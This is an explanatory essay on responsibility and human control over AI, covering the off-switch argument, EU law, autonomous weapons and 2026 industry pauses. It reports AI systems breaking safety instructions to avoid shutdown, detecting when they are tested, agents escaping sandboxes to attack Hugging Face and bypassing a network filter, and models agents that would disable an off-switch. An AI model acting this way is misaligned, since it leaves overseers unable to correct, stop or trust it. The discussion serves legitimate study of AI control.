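In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines undermine the usual way of assigning responsibility. We hold people responsible for what a machine does if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it. But a machine that changes its own rules during use may do things that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias concluded that it would be unfair to hold either of them responsible. He argued that society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

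One objection is that people often take responsibility for risks without being able to predict each harm. If a bank's tests show that 3% of its model's loan refusals are wrong, and the model refuses 10,000 applicants, the bank has accepted about 300 wrong refusals by choosing to use the model, even though it doesn't know which ones they are. The law can also make a company pay for harm without proof that anyone was careless. Most models stop learning before use, so the bank can test the exact version it will run, which wasn't possible with the machines Matthias described.

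Matthias's argument still holds in a narrower form. A court can order compensation, but the refused applicant may also want someone to explain the decision and admit that it was wrong. Some harms are also new, so the bank had no error rate from testing that it could have accepted. Lawmakers can therefore ensure that someone pays compensation, but it is harder to establish who is to blame.

#### Meaningful human control

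The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to close this gap in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They took the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate about autonomous weapons and gave it two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter for those reasons.
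- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that they are morally responsible for its effects.

Suppose the bank wants to refuse loans only to people who can't repay them, but its model refuses people from a poor district who could. The model fails the tracking condition because it doesn't respond to the bank's reason for refusing loans. The tracing condition fails if the model's supplier doesn't know how the bank uses it and nobody at the bank knows how it works.

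Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision, and a clerk who approves every refusal without understanding the model may not help meet either. Stadelmann and colleagues likewise write that a person's nominal presence or formal right of veto isn't enough for meaningful control.

However, the tracking condition is difficult to apply to large networks because it is hard to verify. A network can appear to respond to the right reasons in every test while actually relying on something that merely accompanied them, like the snow in the photographs of huskies. The condition still has some use, because the bank can test for known failures, such as different treatment of equally reliable borrowers from two districts.

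#### When the overseer takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned that having a human overseer can make blame less fair. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it can similarly absorb the blame and protect the system and the company behind it, even if that person had little control over what happened.

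In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The employee behind the wheel was supposed to watch the road but had been looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, blamed her inattention but also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment and for doing too little about its operators' tendency to stop paying attention. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

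The Uber safety driver was at fault, but the company had given her a job that people are known to do badly. A bank may do the same if it adds a reviewer only so that someone is responsible. A reviewer who has 20 seconds for each decision and no access to the customer's records can be blamed for a mistake but has little power to prevent it.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A bank may therefore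 be allowed to refuse a loan automatically, as long as the applicant can have a person review the refusal.

An organization could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign what a computer has effectively decided. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar problem in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders a score for how likely someone is to repay. A woman who had been refused a loan asked for information about her score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that people would otherwise lose protection, because the lender may not know how the agency calculated the score.

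The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

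The Act classes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, but makes an exception for those that detect financial fraud. The bank's loan model will therefore need human oversight under Article 14, while its fraud model won't need it on that basis.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring, but an amending law postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

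Article 14 comes closer to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's idea of control than a simple approval requirement would. But it can only require that overseers have the means to step in, and the experiments on supervision give reasons to doubt that overseers will notice when they should.

### The power to correct and stop

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, pointed out that a machine may act so fast that people can't gather the information they need to interfere before it has finished. In that case, he wrote, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we really want.

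In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. It doesn't need emotions or a survival instinct to have this reason. Suppose a bank's agent earns one point for each complaint it closes and can close 100 today, but there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off before it starts. Its expected score is 90. Disabling the switch would raise that to 100, so a system that simply maximises points would do so if it could.

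#### Why an uncertain machine might defer

Russell's proposed remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. He and three colleagues, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, analysed the idea mathematically in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose the agent is considering a plan that has an 80% chance of being worth 10 points to the bank and a 20% chance of costing it 20. It has three options:

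go ahead = 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

do nothing = 0

let a manager decide = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The third option is best because the manager knows whether the plan is good and will stop it if it isn't. So an agent that wants what the bank wants, but isn't sure what that is, has a reason to leave the off-switch alone.

This reason disappears if the agent is certain that its plan is good, because the manager can then add nothing. It also weakens if the manager makes mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whichever kind of plan it is, the value of letting her decide is:

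0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e

If she is wrong more than a third of the time, this falls below 4, and the agent does better by going ahead without her. The protection therefore depends on the agent's estimates of its own uncertainty and of people's judgement. A model that is confidently wrong about either would bypass the manager when she was most needed. The calculation also does not show that current language models have this kind of uncertainty about their goals.

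#### No scientific guarantee

The UN panel found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. It also found "no scientific guarantees" that agents will follow instructions, and a growing number of cases in which they haven't. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence that they will behave well in use.

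The lack of a guarantee that AI systems will follow instructions can sound more alarming than it is, because nobody can guarantee that a bank's employees will follow them either, and laboratory tests often put models in unusual situations to see what they will do. The more serious problem is that nobody can say how likely a failure is. Engineers can calculate how much weight a bridge will bear and add a safety margin, but they have no comparable calculation for an agent that may behave differently during tests.

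The panel's members broadly agreed with the report, although not every member endorses every point. The panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, went a little further in a United Nations (2026) press release, saying that science can't currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or because of malicious users.

#### AI as normal technology

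In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can keep control of AI much as they have with other powerful technologies. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations are slow to change how they work. That leaves time to notice and fix problems. They also point out that companies can restrict a model's access, monitor it, audit it and install automatic cut-offs, as engineers do with other dangerous systems, so control doesn't depend only on the model having the right goals.

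Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to have good commercial reasons to keep control, since a system that ignores instructions is a bad product. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of directing and supervising AI. They agree with Russell that people should stay in control, but disagree with him about how likely people are to lose it and whether preventing this requires drastic measures.

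The two sides mainly disagree about whether ordinary controls will keep working as AI becomes more capable. The July attack on Hugging Face provides evidence for both. OpenAI's agents escaped from isolated environments, and the company took a week to discover its own role, so commercial incentives hadn't been enough. But the weaknesses were mostly familiar, such as poor network isolation and insufficient monitoring, and people regained control. The attack suggests that a leading developer didn't apply ordinary controls well enough, but it can't show whether those controls would work on much more capable agents.

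Those who favour stronger precautions can reply that too much caution would delay benefits, but a permanent loss of control would be worse because it couldn't be corrected. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that drastic precautions also carry lasting risks. If governments allowed only a few companies to develop advanced AI, for example, those companies could become very powerful, and a failure at one of them could affect everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that make society more resilient whichever forecast is right.

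#### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that risks to people grow as users hand over more control. Their scale of autonomy has five levels. At the first, a program only displays a model's output. At the second, the model chooses between paths in a program. At the third, it selects tools, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code beyond limits people have set.

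The team reviewed research, products and industry surveys, and considered how greater autonomy affects values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. Some risks come from the underlying model and exist at every level of autonomy. For example, language models make factual mistakes, and an agent that acts on one can take a series of harmful actions. For other values, greater autonomy increases both the benefits and the risks. A more autonomous agent can help its user more, but it can also replace employees or encourage people to rely on it too much.

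The highest level of autonomy could still be the right one even if risks grow along with benefits. A bank might accept somewhat more risk in return for much more useful work, and the review by Mitchell and colleagues doesn't measure the size of the risks or the benefits. Their argument is stronger against code that escapes human limits, because such code could override the controls people would use to correct any other mistake. They therefore favour semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control.

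This still allows much automation. A programming agent can write and run code all day without reaching the top level, as long as its environment stays sealed. Mitchell and colleagues all worked at Hugging Face. About a year and a half later, OpenAI's agents escaped from such environments and broke into the company.

### When a machine should refuse an order

Human control can also cause harm when the person giving orders is wrong. In Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, the model for a better response is a guide dog. Trainers teach these dogs to refuse an order to walk forward if a car is coming. Mirsky wants some machines to do the same, and describes five steps that a guide robot could follow:

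1. It has a standing goal, which is to keep its user safe.
2. It interprets the order. "Forward" means that the user wants to cross the road.
3. It works out the plan behind the order, such as reaching the station on the other side.
4. It checks whether the plan is compatible with both the user's aim and her safety, and detects an approaching car.
5. It responds by waiting, suggesting another crossing or refusing to move.

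Working out the plan lets the robot object before there is immediate danger. If the next turn is safe but leads to a crossing the user can't manage, the robot can suggest a different route while she still has a choice. Similarly, software can warn a doctor about a dose that looks wrong before the prescription goes out.

Mirsky also considers much bolder kinds of disobedience. A warehouse robot might break through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire, or a driverless car might exceed the speed limit because a passenger is having a medical emergency. These actions could save lives if the machine is right. But if the fire alarm is false, the robot has taken explosives into the street unnecessarily.

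An AI system that refuses an order usually leaves people with more control than one that breaks a limit. If a bank's AI agent refuses to send a transfer because it looks fraudulent, the manager can check and send the money herself. If the agent raises its own spending limit because it calculates that this would help the bank, she may find out too late. A sensible design could therefore let machines refuse and explain why, but not remove their own limits or resist being switched off. Refusal can also be dangerous, for example if a robot stops in the middle of a road with its user.

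### Autonomous weapons

All four arguments for control apply to weapons, where mistakes can kill people and can't be undone. The ICRC (2020) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A person activates the weapon, which then strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile". The user therefore doesn't choose the specific target and may not know exactly when or where the weapon will strike.

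Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that they can stop incoming missiles faster than people can. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), argued that robots might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers, because fear and anger wouldn't affect their decisions. If so, requiring a soldier's approval could lead to more civilian deaths. But the machines would have to tell civilians from combatants in confusing, unfamiliar surroundings, where learned models are least reliable. Stadelmann and colleagues add that people can show mercy. A soldier may decide not to shoot an enemy whom the law allows him to kill.

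The ICRC proposes that governments ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restrict the rest, but it doesn't demand human approval of every strike. The wording suggested in its August 2026 working paper would prohibit weapons set off by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks (ICRC, 2026). A house becomes a military target only if soldiers use it, which a sensor may be unable to determine.

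American policy is looser. The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define a minimum level or require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before development and again before use, so much of the human judgement may come long before an attack.

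#### The UN talks of 2026

In August 2026, the UN and the ICRC jointly appealed for bans and restrictions on autonomous weapons, calling the targeting of people by machines a "moral red line". ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reports that neither organisation had confirmed the use of such weapons in battle. According to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists report that armed drones that can strike targets independently have been deployed a few times in conflict zones, but they report no widespread use.

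Governments met in Geneva in November to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on binding rules. According to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, about 100 countries supported such rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Decisions under this treaty require consensus, so a single country can block them.

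On 21 November, the governments agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument, and a group of government experts will recommend whether it should be binding. In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, calls the agreement a "significant achievement" and says that a binding treaty is still possible. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference hadn't given a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. Three days later, the ICRC's president told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of war "beyond the limits of human control" (ICRC, 2026).

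Broad support hasn't been enough to overcome the consensus rule. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly that called for negotiations, but such a resolution can't compel anyone to negotiate. Some observers now want a separate process outside the convention, like the one that produced the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. This would avoid a veto, but the countries that object could refuse to join, as the United States and Russia did with the landmine treaty.

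### What AI companies did in 2026

AI companies' decisions in 2026 suggest that they consider it essential to be able to stop AI training and testing, even as they let agents do more without approval. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

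OpenAI paused work again in September after an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of tools for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

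These decisions show that people at the companies could still stop their systems, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The companies gave up time and probably revenue by pausing, which makes their concern more credible than a statement alone would. But several of the pauses came only after agents had escaped their limits. The companies also still had the models on their own computers, so the pauses provide little evidence about whether anyone could stop a system that had copied itself elsewhere.

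Competition makes it harder for companies to stop development voluntarily. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies admit outside evaluators and coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate internationally. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the pace needed to be controlled. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

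Later that month, six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so each company decides whether to pause.
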